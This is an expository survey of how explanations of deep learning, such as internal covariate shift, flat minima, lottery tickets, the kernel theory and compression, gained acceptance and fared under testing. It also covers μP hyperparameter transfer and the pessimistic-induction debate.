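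*Learning is Forgetting* (2026) extends the idea to large language models and treats their training as lossy compression, in which a code may drop details as long as the errors stay acceptable. A network can fit this description without a separate compression phase, as Saxe and colleagues' network with 70 irrelevant inputs did. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) cites Gabrié and colleagues' supporting finding that ReLU networks can compress when the input contains both relevant and irrelevant information. It also cites a study that found both phases in VGG-16 on CIFAR-10. The weaker claim, that networks tend to lose information their task doesn't require, is plausible, but it doesn't explain why the details they keep are the ones that matter for new data.

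Other researchers use the bottleneck to design training methods rather than to describe ordinary training. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) adds a compression penalty to networks that predict human-readable concepts before they predict a label. Such a penalty can be useful even if networks trained without it never compress.

Another version of the compression explanation concerns information in the weights. Shwartz-Ziv's thesis cites several proofs that the mutual information between the training data and the learned weights limits the generalization gap. A network that has memorized random labels must store them in its weights, so this measure can distinguish memorization from learning, which the information in a layer's activations often fails to do.

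## How did these explanations gain acceptance?

Leading researchers praised Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's compression theory on the basis of plots from one very small network. The other explanations spread in different ways. Internal covariate shift was introduced with a method that worked, the lottery ticket hypothesis had a memorable name, and flat minima were easy to picture. Capacity theory and the neural tangent kernel rested on correct theorems. In each case, many researchers came to believe more than the evidence supported. Other researchers usually published a serious test within three years, but some teaching texts still presented the covariate-shift explanation in 2026, eight years after experiments contradicted it.

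### Routes to acceptance

There is little direct evidence about why researchers believed these explanations, so the likely reasons have to be inferred from the papers and from how others cited them.

Ioffe and Szegedy put their explanation of batch normalization in the title of their paper, *Batch Normalization: Accelerating Deep Network Training by Reducing Internal Covariate Shift*, so anyone who cited the method also repeated the explanation. Engineers who tried the method could confirm that it sped up training. This was good evidence that the method worked, but they would have seen the same speedup if the explanation had been wrong.

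A good name can make separate claims look like one. Frankle and Carbin's experiments supported the claim that small networks contain winning tickets. Their conjecture that large networks train well because they contain more tickets was untested, but it was also called the lottery ticket hypothesis. The name "internal covariate shift" helped in a different way, by sounding like a special case of a problem that statisticians already understood.

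The idea that flat minima generalize better owes much of its acceptance to a drawing of a wide valley beside a narrow one, which makes the advantage of flatness seem obvious. But the drawing shows only one weight, so it leaves out the reparametrizations that change sharpness without changing the network's function.

The kernel theorem and the capacity bounds are correct, and readers who trusted the proofs could easily come to believe that practical networks behave as the proofs assume. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt criticize a related habit they call "mathiness", which is mixing formal and informal claims so loosely that readers cannot tell what the mathematics supports. One of their examples is the paper that introduced Adam, which included a convergence theorem for convex problems although Adam was mainly used on non-convex ones.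 Other researchers later found an error in the proof, but Adam remained a standard training method, which suggests that its users had never relied on the theorem.

The plots of the two compression phases persuaded readers because the plots seemed to show a theory's prediction coming true. They could not see from the curves that the fall in information came from how the researchers had sorted activations into bins.

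### From speculation to common knowledge

Researchers quickly accepted internal covariate shift as fact. In a 2015 paper quoted by Lipton and Steinhardt, Hyeonwoo Noh, Seunghoon Hong and Bohyung Han wrote that it was "well known" that deep networks are "very hard to optimize due to the internal-covariate-shift problem". Batch normalization had appeared that same year. *Normalization Propagation* (2016) credited Ioffe and Szegedy with having "identified an important problem", attributed the improvement in performance to solving it, and proposed another method for the same purpose. *Recurrent Batch Normalization* (2016) also presented the shift as a problem in deep networks. Passages like these gave later writers more papers to cite, but no new evidence about the cause of the improvement.

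*Understanding Batch Normalization* reports that researchers disagreed about the explanation. Some found it satisfying, while others thought batch normalization worked by making the loss better conditioned, meaning more evenly steep in different directions, or by making it safer to update all the layers at once. The paper mentions only one earlier empirical study of the method, a master's thesis, so for three years very few people seem to have investigated why one of the field's most popular techniques worked.

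Lipton and Steinhardt used internal covariate shift as their main example of speculation presented as explanation. They note that Ioffe and Szegedy appear to state technical facts from the abstract onward, but never specify how to measure a change in a distribution. Suppose a unit's activations follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. One possible update raises the mean to 1, and another instead raises the standard deviation to 3. Only the first causes any shift if we measure the change in the mean, but the second causes almost six times as much as the first (2.9 versus 0.5) if we measure the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original distribution. Without a chosen measure, two researchers could correctly reach opposite conclusions about whether a method had reduced the shift.

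The name was misleading too. In statistics, as Lipton and Steinhardt note, covariate shift means that the inputs change while the relation between inputs and labels stays the same, as when photographs of cats are blurred but still show cats. Updates inside a network may not preserve that relation. Imagine a hidden unit that outputs 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, in a data set with equal numbers of each. If an update to the earlier layers reverses the sign, the distribution of outputs is the same as before, but a later layer that relied on the unit will now get every animal wrong. This is not covariate shift, because the relation has changed, and batch normalization would not prevent it. Even so, when Lipton and Steinhardt wrote, a Google Scholar search for "covariate shift" listed the batch normalization paper first.

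Lipton and Steinhardt did not present this as one team's failing. Steinhardt himself had claimed that high-dimensional data makes a learning system easier to attack, without running an experiment to measure the effect of dimensionality. They also thank Ioffe, among others, for commenting on their draft.

### The alchemy debate

Researchers had already argued publicly about batch normalization. In December 2017, Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht received a "test of time" award at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and used their talk to warn that practical success had advanced faster than understanding. They compared the field's methods to alchemy and gave batch normalization as an example of a technique that nobody understood.

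The reaction was strong enough that Rahimi and Recht (2017) published a clarification, *An Addendum to Alchemy*. They explained that they had used "alchemy" to describe a way of working that gets practical results, not as an insult. By "rigor" they mainly meant better experiments, not more mathematics. They complained that empirical work had come to mean "beating benchmarks" or trying things until something worked, and wanted researchers to run controlled experiments as physicists do. They also regretted that Rahimi, in a moment of stage panic, had skipped a sentence praising how well batch normalization works.

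The addendum also corrects one of the talk's examples, which relied on the kind of untested explanation that the talk criticized. Rahimi and Recht had said that a small change in how a computer rounded numbers stopped a network from training, and had offered this as a sign of how fragile gradient descent is. Within days, a colleague traced the failure to a software bug. The new rounding had changed one of Adam's settings from 0.999 to 1, which caused divisions by zero.

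Yann LeCun, in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, called the comparison with alchemy insulting and wrong. He argued that engineering has almost always come before theory, and gave the telescope, the steam engine, the airplane and radio as examples. In his view, this is because theorists prefer simple phenomena and study complicated ones only once they have practical importance. He also thought the criticism was dangerous. Researchers had abandoned neural networks for more than ten years because nobody could guarantee that training would converge, even though the networks had worked well in many situations. He compared choosing methods for their theory to looking for lost keys under a street light because the light is better there.

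Rahimi replied in *Response to Yann LeCun* that the problem was teaching, not theory. Experienced researchers build good intuitions by running many experiments, but newcomers see only whole models that work for no apparent reason. He asked for "simple experiments" and "simple theorems" that would let people share what they had learned. He also agreed that the alchemical approach speeds up progress.

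The two sides disagreed less than their tone suggests. LeCun's history is a good argument against rejecting a method because it lacks a theory, but Rahimi and Recht had not proposed doing that. His argument also does not fit batch normalization very well, because the field already had an explanation of the method that many people accepted but lacked a test of it. Santurkar and colleagues published one the following year, in which they added noise to normalized layers. The test needed no new mathematics, and it used a standard network and a standard set of small images, both available in 2015. This supports Rahimi and Recht's request for simple experiments.

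### Texts that still teach the explanation

Santurkar and colleagues called the covariate-shift account "the popular belief" when they rejected it in 2018. Some later papers did not reflect this rejection. *An Empirical Analysis of the Shift and Scale Parameters in BatchNorm* (2023) calls internal covariate shift "a known issue for deep neural nets", although it says there is no consensus on why batch normalization works. *Bug or Feature$^2$* (2026) cites Santurkar and colleagues as having found "additional benefits beyond distributional stability". A reader who did not look up the 2018 paper would think it had confirmed the old explanation and added to it.

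Several recent introductions present the shift as the problem that normalization solves:

- *Machine Learning* (2025) is fairly cautious. It teaches that the changing distributions in hidden layers "may pose challenges" for later layers and gives this as the reason for normalizing them.
- *End-to-End Deep Learning in Wireless Communication Systems* (2026) adds a quantitative claim, that batch normalization's effectiveness at reducing covariate shift is "directly proportional to the batch size". But on Santurkar and colleagues' measure, normalized networks often had more shift than unnormalized ones.
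- *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), from September, describes later layers as "constantly chasing a moving target" and credits the steadier distributions with allowing higher learning rates.

Other texts include the correction but give it less prominence. *Deep Learning for Physicists*, lecture notes by Masanori Hanada, states in the main text that batch and layer normalization are "used to resolve the problem of internal covariate shift". A footnote adds that this was the original motivation, that the real reason is "still debated", and that one paper credits a smoother loss. The notes are accurate as a whole, but a student who skips the footnote will learn the explanation as fact.

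*Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance*, from May 2026, also describes a moving target and illustrates it with a drawing of drifting distributions. It then reports Santurkar and colleagues' argument that smoothness is the better explanation, and calls the two views complementary, with smoothness "the more directly testable one". This is generous to the covariate-shift account, which researchers had tested directly and which had failed.

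The 2021 version of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* described the original explanation of batch normalization as apparently invalid. The current chapter, *Normalization Layers*, attributes the method's benefits to several effects that go "beyond internal covariate shift", which could suggest that reducing the shift is one of them. It also says that a full explanation remains open. It puts the most emphasis on the fact that a normalized layer's output does not depend on the scale of its weights, which Ioffe and Szegedy had listed as an additional benefit.

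The chapter supports this with an experiment on LeNet, a small image classifier, using pictures of clothing. Without normalization, the network reached 84–87% accuracy only at learning rates between about 1 and 3. With it, accuracy was about 85% or higher at every rate tried from 0.03 to 10. The chapter presents this as what its analysis predicted. But the experiment only compares networks with and without the whole method, so it confirms that batch normalization makes the learning rate easier to choose without showing which of its effects is responsible. Ioffe and Szegedy's evidence in 2015 had the same weakness. A more informative exercise in the chapter asks students to hold the learning rate of the unnormalized output layer at 0.1 while raising the rate for the other layers, to find out whether the output layer limits the usable range.

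These texts suggest why the old explanation lasts, though there are too few of them to show how common it still is. Most are for beginners or for people in other fields, who need a short reason for using the method and are unlikely to follow the research on it. The moving-target explanation takes one sentence, whereas the current alternative is a list of effects whose relative importance nobody knows.

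Specialists have been more open about the uncertainty. In July 2025, the International Conference on Machine Learning gave Ioffe and Szegedy its test of time award for the paper. The award talk was titled "Batch Normalization: the right, the wrong, and the unexpected", and *BatchNorm ten years on* (2025) reports that the talk covered later research into whether the proposed reasons were correct. The award recognized a method that had changed the field, so it does not count as an endorsement of the explanation.

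### How long the claims went untested

The table gives the year of each claim and of the first test that seriously threatened it.

| Explanation | Claim | First serious test | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks generalize because their capacity is limited | Standard by the 1990s | 2016: networks fit random labels | The theorems, and some informative bounds based on compression |
| Batch normalization works by reducing internal covariate shift | 2015 | 2018: noise added after normalization | Normalization protects training against unstable inputs, but this has not been shown to cause the speedup |
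| Flat minima generalize better | 1997, revived in 2016 | 2017: reparametrization and longer training | A correlation among similar convolutional networks |
| Large networks train well because they contain winning tickets | 2018 | 2018: fresh weights at the usual learning rate | Winning tickets in small networks, and similar subnetworks early in the training of larger ones |
| Networks learn like a fixed kernel | 2018 | 2018: practical networks made lazy | An exact account of certain infinitely wide networks, and a good approximation for some fine-tuning |
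| Networks generalize by compressing their inputs | 2017 | 2018: networks with ReLUs | A tendency to group inputs that need the same answer |

Four of the six claims faced a serious test within three years, and the claim about flat minima did so within a year of its revival. Which tests count as serious is partly a matter of judgment. Peter Bartlett's work in the 1990s, for example, had already cast doubt on counting weights as a measure of capacity. The long wait after Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's 1997 paper may be partly due to the period LeCun describes, when few people were studying neural networks.

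Researchers in the same field ran these tests, and some had a stake in the result. Frankle narrowed his own hypothesis, and several people who had developed the kernel theory helped show its limits. This is a better record than the alchemy comparison suggests. But the table includes only explanations that someone eventually tested, so we can't tell from it how many others remain untested.

### Proposed causes

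Lipton and Steinhardt suggest several reasons why weak explanations get published, which they label as speculation. One is that conference reviewers usually see a paper only once. If they reject a paper with strong results and a doubtful explanation, they have no guarantee that the next version will fix the explanation, so they may feel that they have to accept the paper.

There is good evidence that published papers misidentify the source of their results. Lipton and Steinhardt cite work by Gábor Melis, Chris Dyer and Phil Blunsom, who found that a series of improvements in language modelling came from better choices of hyperparameters, not from the new architectures that earlier papers had credited. With equally careful tuning, a design that had hardly changed since 1997 did best. This shows that mistaken explanations passed review, but it doesn't show that reviewers accepted them because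 of the benchmark results. The evidence on what reviewers want is mostly anecdotal, such as Lipton's recollection that an experienced colleague advised him to add more equations to a paper. Researchers could test this directly by giving reviewers versions of the same paper with and without a speculative explanation, and with stronger or weaker results, and comparing their scores.

Another proposed cause is that researchers gain little by testing other people's explanations. The near absence of empirical studies of batch normalization before 2018 fits this idea, though it could also mean that people were satisfied with the existing account. The random-label experiment is evidence against it, because that experiment became one of the best-known results in the field, and Lipton and Steinhardt cite it as a model. A plausible conjecture is that researchers get recognition for refuting an explanation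 but not for confirming what everyone believes, which would give them reason to test only the explanations they already doubted.

The field's rapid growth since about 2012 may also have left too few experienced reviewers. This shortage cannot be the whole explanation, because the complaints are much older. Lipton and Steinhardt cite Drew McDermott, who in 1976 criticized AI researchers for using suggestive names and for failing to separate speculation from technical claims. They also suspect that the press and investors reward exciting stories. This could have helped the compression theory, which received enthusiastic coverage, but there is no sign that publicity helped internal covariate shift.

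The evidence is strongest for undefined terms, because anyone can check the texts. Santurkar and colleagues had to supply their own measure of internal covariate shift. *An Empirical Analysis of the Shift and Scale Parameters in BatchNorm* describes the shift as a difference between the distributions in different layers. That is a different concept, since such a difference would exist even in a network that had stopped training. When a term has several meanings, a defender can answer a failed test by choosing another one.

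Even so, a clear definition does not guarantee an early test, because someone also has to think of the right experiment and have a reason to run it. Frankle and Carbin defined a winning ticket precisely, and other researchers challenged their results within the year. VC dimension is defined just as precisely, but decades passed before Zhang and colleagues trained networks on random labels.

Stricter standards would delay some important results. Lipton and Steinhardt acknowledge that the 2012 paper that began deep learning's rise in image recognition combined several techniques without testing them separately, and that some later turned out to be unnecessary. The results were so important, and the experiments so expensive, that waiting might not have been worthwhile. Ioffe and Szegedy could make a similar case for publishing batch normalization when they did, but they could have called their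 explanation a hypothesis without delaying the paper.

Lipton and Steinhardt agree that the field corrects itself, but they argue that it does so through debates like these. They suggest, among other things, that journals publish more retrospective surveys that remove exaggerated claims. For batch normalization, such surveys would probably help outsiders most, since a physicist or a wireless engineer has little reason to read the 2018 experiments.

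## Did the explanations guide progress even where they were wrong?

A wrong explanation guided progress if it led researchers to a working method that they probably would not have tried otherwise. An explanation that researchers attached to a method after it worked does not count. Internal covariate shift and flat minima met this standard a few times, and the case for lottery tickets is weaker. The clearest success came from researchers who studied why the kernel theory failed to describe practical networks.

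The main evidence is what each method's inventors wrote about why they developed it. This evidence is imperfect, because inventors can present a lucky discovery as if a theory had predicted it.

### Normalization after batch normalization

The mistaken explanation behind batch normalization probably did guide progress. Ioffe and Szegedy designed the method to reduce internal covariate shift, and it became one of the most widely used in the field. The explanation may not have been essential, since engineers already normalized their input data and could have extended the practice to hidden layers for other reasons.

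The explanation also led to at least one extension of batch normalization. Recurrent networks process a sequence step by step, passing their hidden state from each step to the next. Earlier researchers had applied batch normalization only to the new input at each step. *Recurrent Batch Normalization* proposed normalizing the hidden state as well, to reduce internal covariate shift between time steps.

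In *Layer Normalization* (2016), Ba, Kiros and Hinton mainly wanted to remove two practical limits of batch normalization. Batch normalization needs reasonably large batches, and in a recurrent network it needs separate averages for each time step, which causes trouble when a test sequence is longer than any training sequence. Layer normalization avoids both problems by computing the mean and variance across the units of a layer, and it works even with a batch of one. But Ba and colleagues also argued that a change in one layer's output tends to shift all the inputs to the next layer together, and that fixing the mean and variance within a layer would reduce this "covariate shift". The practical limits were reason enough to look for an alternative, but the older covariate shift explanation may have influenced which one they chose.

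*Group Normalization* (2018) divides a layer's channels into groups and normalizes each group separately. The paper traces this idea to a different source, older computer vision methods that built image features in groups and often normalized them by group.

### Weight averaging and large batches

Sharpness-aware minimization has the best claim to descend from the flat-minima hypothesis, because its training objective is almost a literal translation of it. The claim is weaker for weight averaging, which replaces a network's final weights with an average of its weights at several points in training. The influential 2018 paper on it by Pavel Izmailov and colleagues has "Wider Optima" in its title, but statisticians had studied averaging for stochastic gradient descent since the late 1980s, before Hochreiter and Schmidhuber wrote about flat minima. Averaging cancels some of the noise in the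 training steps, which was reason enough to try it without the hypothesis.

The hypothesis could also have done harm, because engineers would have had little reason to spread training over hundreds of processors if large batches inevitably led to sharp minima and poor generalization. Less than a year after Keskar and colleagues' paper, Goyal, Dollár and colleagues (2017) tested large-batch training on ImageNet in *Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD*. They trained ResNet-50 with a batch size of 8,192 and got a validation error of 23.74%, compared with 23.60% for a batch size of 256. The difference was about as large as the variation between runs. Training took one hour on 256 processors, compared with 29 hours on eight.

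They multiplied the learning rate by the same factor as the batch size. This might work if the gradients hardly change over k small steps. With a learning rate of η, those steps move the weights by η times the sum of k gradients. One large step on the same examples moves them by its own learning rate times the average of those gradients, so the two movements are nearly equal when the large step's learning rate is kη. Here k was 32, so the learning rate rose from 0.1 to 3.2.

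The gradients do change quickly at the start of training, so Goyal and colleagues raised the learning rate gradually over the first five epochs. These are their results for 90 epochs of training:

| Batch size | Learning rate | Warmup | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.1 | None | 23.60% |
| 8,192 | 3.2 | None | 24.84% |
| 8,192 | 3.2 | Constant low rate for 5 epochs | 25.88% |
| 8,192 | 3.2 | Gradual | 23.74% |
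| 8,192 | 0.1 × √32 | Gradual | 26.22% |
| 8,192 | 0.1 | None | 41.67% |

Without warmup, training error rose by about 2.1 percentage points and validation error by 1.2. The rise in training error means the problem was in optimization, not generalization. Networks pretrained with either batch size did equally well when adapted to detect objects, so their features were equally useful. The large-batch network was trained with only 1/32 as many updates as the small-batch one, which also limits Hoffer and colleagues' conclusion that large-batch training needs more updates.

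Keskar and colleagues' measurements may still be correct. Their large batches contained 10% of the training data, whereas Goyal and colleagues' batches of 8,192 images contained about 0.6% of ImageNet. Goyal and colleagues' error rose to 24.79% at a batch size of about 16,000, and training diverged beyond about 65,000, which is only 5% of the data. They also computed batch normalization's averages over 32 images at a time, whatever the total batch size, which preserved one source of small-batch noise.

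The belief that large batches generalize worse seems to have slowed the field little. Before anyone blamed sharp minima, Alex Krizhevsky had reported a one-point rise in error when he increased the batch size from 128 to 1,024, so engineers already had a measured reason for caution. *ImageNet Training in Minutes* (2017) cited Keskar and colleagues' finding as an obstacle and set out to overcome it. By the time of He, Xue and colleagues' survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), engineers could train with very large batches on thousands of processors, although accuracy still fell above some batch size, such as 32,000 examples. The survey calls the cause of the generalization gap debatable, so engineers made this progress without an agreed explanation.

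### What lottery tickets led to

Jeffares and van der Schaar credit the lottery ticket hypothesis with wide influence. In their view, quantization (storing weights with fewer bits), parameter-efficient fine-tuning (adapting a model by training only a few of its parameters) and methods that remove weights during or after training all build on the intuition that only a small subset of weights is critical to performance.

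That intuition comes from older work on pruning. Frankle and Carbin added the claim that the surviving weights' initial values mattered. Quantization and parameter-efficient fine-tuning usually start from a trained model, so they do not depend on that claim. The lottery ticket hypothesis may still have drawn researchers' attention to sparsity, but a shared theme is weak evidence that anyone needed the hypothesis to think of these methods.

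The drawbacks are easier to identify. Researchers put effort into methods for pruning networks before training, such as SNIP, GraSP and SynFlow. Frankle and colleagues found that these methods beat random pruning but produced less accurate networks than pruning after training. Jeffares and van der Schaar report that 389 papers accepted at three leading conferences in 2024 contained the phrase "double descent", "grokking" or "lottery ticket", which gives a rough idea of how much attention such topics receive. Many of these papers probably mention the topic only in passing, and the experiments often need little compute, so the count does not measure how much work was wasted.

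### A scaling rule derived from theory

In all of LeCun's historical examples, engineering came before theory. Theory came first for the maximal update parametrization (μP), a set of rules for changing a network's initial weights and learning rates as the network gets wider. Yang and Hu (2020) derived it in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* while looking for an infinite-width limit in which networks learn features.

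A linear network with one input and n hidden units shows the problem they solved:

f(x) = Σ vᵢuᵢx

At x = 1, the value of each hidden unit is its input weight uᵢ. One step of gradient descent changes each output weight vᵢ by η_v θuᵢ and each input weight by η_u θvᵢ, where η_v and η_u are the two layers' learning rates and θ depends on the error. Ignoring a small term, the output changes by

η_v θ Σuᵢ² + η_u θ Σvᵢ²

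Under the standard scaling, the input weights start with magnitudes of about 1 and the output weights with about 1/√n. The first sum is then about n and the second about 1, so with a fixed learning rate the change in the output grows in proportion to the width n. Dividing both learning rates by n prevents this, but the hidden units then hardly change, and at infinite width not at all.

μP starts the output weights at about 1/n instead, and sets η_v to 1/n and η_u to n. Both terms then equal θ at every width. With θ = 0.1, one step has these approximate effects:

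| Scaling | Width | Change in output | Typical change in a hidden unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, learning rate 1 | 100 | 10 | 0.01 |
| Standard, learning rate 1 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.001 |
| Standard, learning rate 1/n | 100 | 0.1 | 0.0001 |
| Standard, learning rate 1/n | 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.0000001 |
| μP | 100 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| μP | 10,000 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Deeper networks also have hidden weights, which connect one wide layer to another. Adam needs different rules from gradient descent because it makes the size of each step nearly independent of the size of the gradient. A hidden unit adds up n inputs, so if every weight moves by η in a helpful direction, the sum can change by about nη, and η has to shrink as 1/n. When the width doubles, the rules are:

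| Weights | Variance of initial weights | Learning rate, gradient descent | Learning rate, Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Unchanged | Doubled | Unchanged |
| Hidden | Halved | Unchanged | Halved |
| Output | Quartered | Halved | Halved |

Yang and Hu proved that, within a broad family of scalings, some make training unstable at large widths and some leave the network's function unchanged. Each of the others leads to either feature learning or kernel behaviour at infinite width, but never both. The standard scaling, with a learning rate small enough for stability, leads to kernel behaviour. μP is the scaling under which every layer changes as much as it can without instability.

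The kernel and μP limits give very different results on Word2Vec, a method that learns a list of numbers for each word and can then complete analogies such as "man is to woman as king is to what?" In the kernel limit, the word representations stay random, so accuracy is practically zero. On one text collection, the μP limit reached 43.3%, and finite networks got closer to that figure as they got wider, with 41.6% at a width of 256 and 42.6% at 1,024.

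### Tuning a small network to train a large one

The practical benefit was hyperparameter transfer. Engineers usually find a good learning rate by trying many, which is too expensive for the largest models. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Tensor Programs V*, reasoned that if training approaches a definite limit as width grows, the best learning rate should too. Engineers could then tune a narrow network and copy its settings to a wide one. Copying fails under the standard scaling. In a small image classifier, the best learning rate shifted roughly tenfold as the width rose from 256 to 8,192, whereas under μP it stayed about the same.

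Their fairest comparison used a translation model with 40 million parameters. With the compute needed to try five settings on the full model, they could try 64 on a version a quarter as wide and copy the best to the full model. Over 25 repeats of each search, the median translation score was 35.33 with this transfer and 35.00 with direct tuning. Transfer was also more reliable, with a 25th-percentile score of 35.27 compared with 33.62 for direct tuning. When they copied settings under the standard scaling, training diverged.

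They also tuned BERT-large, a language model with 350 million parameters, using a model with 13 million. Its test loss was 1.683, compared with 1.731 for a well-tuned published version. For a GPT-3 model with 6.7 billion parameters, they searched for settings on a model 168 times smaller, using 7% of the compute of the full training run. The tuned 6.7-billion-parameter model performed about as well as the original GPT-3 model with 13 billion parameters. However, that comparison overstates the method's benefit, because the tuned model also used more precise arithmetic and a different form of attention from the baseline. They discovered the difference in attention only after the experiments.

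Developers adopted μP widely. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) lists several open language models trained with variants of it. The paper adds that Grok-2's configuration files suggest that model used μP too, and that the GPT-4 report cites a key paper on the method.

### What the kernel theory's failure contributed

Yang and Hu called the absence of feature learning a "fatal weakness" of the kernel theory as a model of practical networks. Because Jacot and colleagues had stated exactly how their network scaled with width, they could trace this absence to that scaling and change it. Nobody could have corrected internal covariate shift in the same way, since it had no agreed definition.

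The kernel theory also contributed mathematical tools. In an appendix on the history of their work, Yang and Hu explain that the method behind μP, called Tensor Programs, dates from February 2019, when it was mainly used to extend kernel limits to other architectures. By April it was clear that the same method could track all of training and compute a limit with feature learning. The paper on μP came out after three others that rebuilt the method's foundations.

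Researchers might have reached μP without the kernel theory. Others had already studied a "mean field" limit in which networks with one hidden layer learn features, and μP is equivalent to it for those networks. Extending that limit to deep networks with ordinary random weights was the hard part, and tools developed for kernels made that easier. The kernel theory therefore probably led researchers to μP sooner, although nobody can say how much sooner.

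### Why does the transfer work?

μP passes the counterfactual test, since few engineers would have guessed a separate rule for each type of weight. But the theory behind it explains only part of its success. *Tensor Programs V* already pointed out a puzzle. Transfer is useful only if the best learning rate settles at a small width while performance keeps improving at larger ones, and Yang, Hu and colleagues did not know why this happens.

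Kosson and colleagues found that one of μP's main assumptions holds only briefly in language model training. μP assumes that weight updates line up with a layer's inputs better than the weights themselves do, by a factor that grows with the square root of the width. It therefore makes each update four times smaller relative to the weights when a network is 16 times as wide. But in their measurements, the advantage soon disappeared at every width, so the reduction was a mistake for most of training.

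Weight decay corrects the mistake. In AdamW, the usual version of Adam with weight decay, the relative size of the updates eventually settles at a level proportional to √(ηλ), where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. For the wider network, μP divides η by 16. If engineers also multiply λ by 16, the product ηλ is unchanged, so the reduction in relative update size fades during training. Several teams had already found that learning rates transfer well only when λ is scaled this way. Kosson and colleagues conclude that μP mostly acts as an extra warmup, and they could largely replace it with a longer explicit warmup.

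*Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (Kalra and Barkeshli, 2026) credits a different part of μP. It identifies four differences between μP and a standard scaling whose learning rates all shrink as 1/n, and tests all 16 combinations. Nearly all the benefit came from μP's higher learning rate for the embedding layer, which turns each word or word fragment into a list of numbers. This layer looks up its output instead of adding up n inputs, so its learning rate should not shrink with width. Raising that one rate made the standard scaling transfer about as well as μP.

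The two findings are compatible, because in every combination they tested, Kalra and Barkeshli adjusted weight decay as Kosson and colleagues recommend. Kalra and Barkeshli's result also supports part of the original theory. *Tensor Programs V* warned that shrinking every learning rate would leave wide models unable to learn their word embeddings. The theory was right that the embedding layer learned too slowly, even though its assumptions about the other layers do not hold for long.

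Other recent results show the limits of the method:

- *Scaling Laws for Behavioral Foundation Models over User Event Sequences* (2026) reports that the best learning rate under μP was the same at three of four model sizes, but that the default set-up reached a lower loss at all four.
- *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) finds good transfer across width in models that use only some of their weights for each input, although longer training runs still need lower learning rates.
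- *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) credits Hayou with the first formal proof of transfer across width, also from 2026, which covers only linear networks.

### Are puzzles worth studying?

Jeffares and van der Schaar see little value in explaining double descent, grokking or lottery tickets for its own sake, because these phenomena rarely cause problems for people who build practical systems. An explanation devised to fit particular puzzles, like their parody about prime numbers, gives no guidance elsewhere. But these puzzles are easy to reproduce and can expose errors in broader theories. Double descent, for example, led researchers to reconsider how test error depends on a model's size. Jeffares and van der Schaar therefore recommend choosing research by its likely practical value and testing whether each explanation makes correct predictions outside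 the setting that inspired it.

They accept that some researchers are motivated only by curiosity, but argue that most people in deep learning want their work to be useful eventually. They also accept that some researchers already use puzzles to improve broad theories, but say that many papers do not. They answer the objection that nobody can predict which theories will be useful by arguing that funders and researchers make such predictions all the time, and that a noisy estimate is better than a random one.

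The history of μP supports their preference for broad theories. Yang and Hu classified a whole family of scalings rather than patching the kernel theory to fit a few more experiments, and the classification led to rules for networks that nobody had yet trained. The history gives less support to choosing research by its expected usefulness. Yang and Hu's largest experiments in 2020 used linear networks with one hidden layer, and their stated aim was to understand feature learning, so a reviewer who ranked proposals by practical value might well have placed theirs low. This is only one case, and a selected one, since much other work on infinitely wide networks has had no comparable benefit.

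Grokking is harder to classify. Jeffares and van der Schaar report that it led Prieto and colleagues to study numerical errors in softmax, the function that turns a network's outputs into probabilities, and to develop a more stable version. Close study of one odd effect can therefore also produce something of wider use.

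## Does a record of failed theories give reason to doubt current ones?

Several influential explanations of deep learning turned out to be wrong or much narrower than researchers had thought. Expecting current explanations to fail for that reason is an example of what philosophers call the pessimistic induction, which they have debated for decades, mostly with examples from physics and chemistry. Their debate suggests that a list of failures is little help in judging whether a particular current explanation is true. We can learn more from whether that explanation has passed tests it would probably have failed if it were false.

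### Laudan's argument

Scientific realists hold that the best theories of mature sciences are at least approximately true, and that the unseen things they describe, such as atoms, exist. Their main argument is that the success of science would otherwise be a miracle. In *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, Laudan (1981) replied that many successful theories described things that do not exist. His twelve examples include the theories that heat is a fluid called caloric and that burning releases a substance called phlogiston.

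The optical aether, a medium that supposedly carried light waves, is one of Laudan's best examples. Physicists used it to explain reflection, refraction and polarization. Augustin Fresnel's version also implied that the shadow of a circular disc should have a bright spot at its centre, and experiments found the spot. James Clerk Maxwell thought the aether was better confirmed than any other theoretical entity in physics, yet physicists now believe it doesn't exist. Laudan guessed that for every successful theory whose central terms refer to real things, there were half a dozen successful ones whose terms do not. He acknowledged that testing this properly would require a much more extensive search of the historical record.

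The parallel with deep learning is weaker than it looks, because much of the success in deep learning was the success of methods rather than explanations. The bright spot was strong evidence for Fresnel's theory because the prediction was surprising. Faster training with batch normalization was much weaker evidence for the covariate-shift explanation, since several rival explanations implied it too. When such an explanation fails, we have reason to distrust others with equally weak support, but little reason to distrust explanations that have made accurate and surprising predictions.

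Neural networks are also easier to examine than the aether was. Simon and colleagues point out that researchers can record every weight, activation and gradient, so the main obstacle to a theory is complexity, not hidden laws. False explanations should therefore be easier to detect than they were in nineteenth-century physics. However, realists can argue that physics has better methods now than it did in 1830, and that argument is harder to make for deep learning. Researchers proposed most of its failed explanations within the last ten years or so, often using the same kinds of evidence as they do now.

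### What survives when a theory fails

Some realists accept Laudan's examples but deny that scientists abandoned the old theories completely. John Worrall proposed in 1989 that a theory's mathematical structure often survives even after scientists reject its account of what exists. For example, Fresnel's equations for how much light a surface reflects reappear in Maxwell's electromagnetic theory, and physicists still use them though they no longer believe in the aether.

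Deep learning has a similar case in the linear scaling rule, which Goyal and colleagues used to set the learning rate for large batches. The rule survived a change in its justification when theorists later derived it by treating training as a continuous random process. According to Simon and colleagues, an extension of this approach leads to a further prediction, that the learning rate for methods such as Adam should instead grow with the square root of the batch size.

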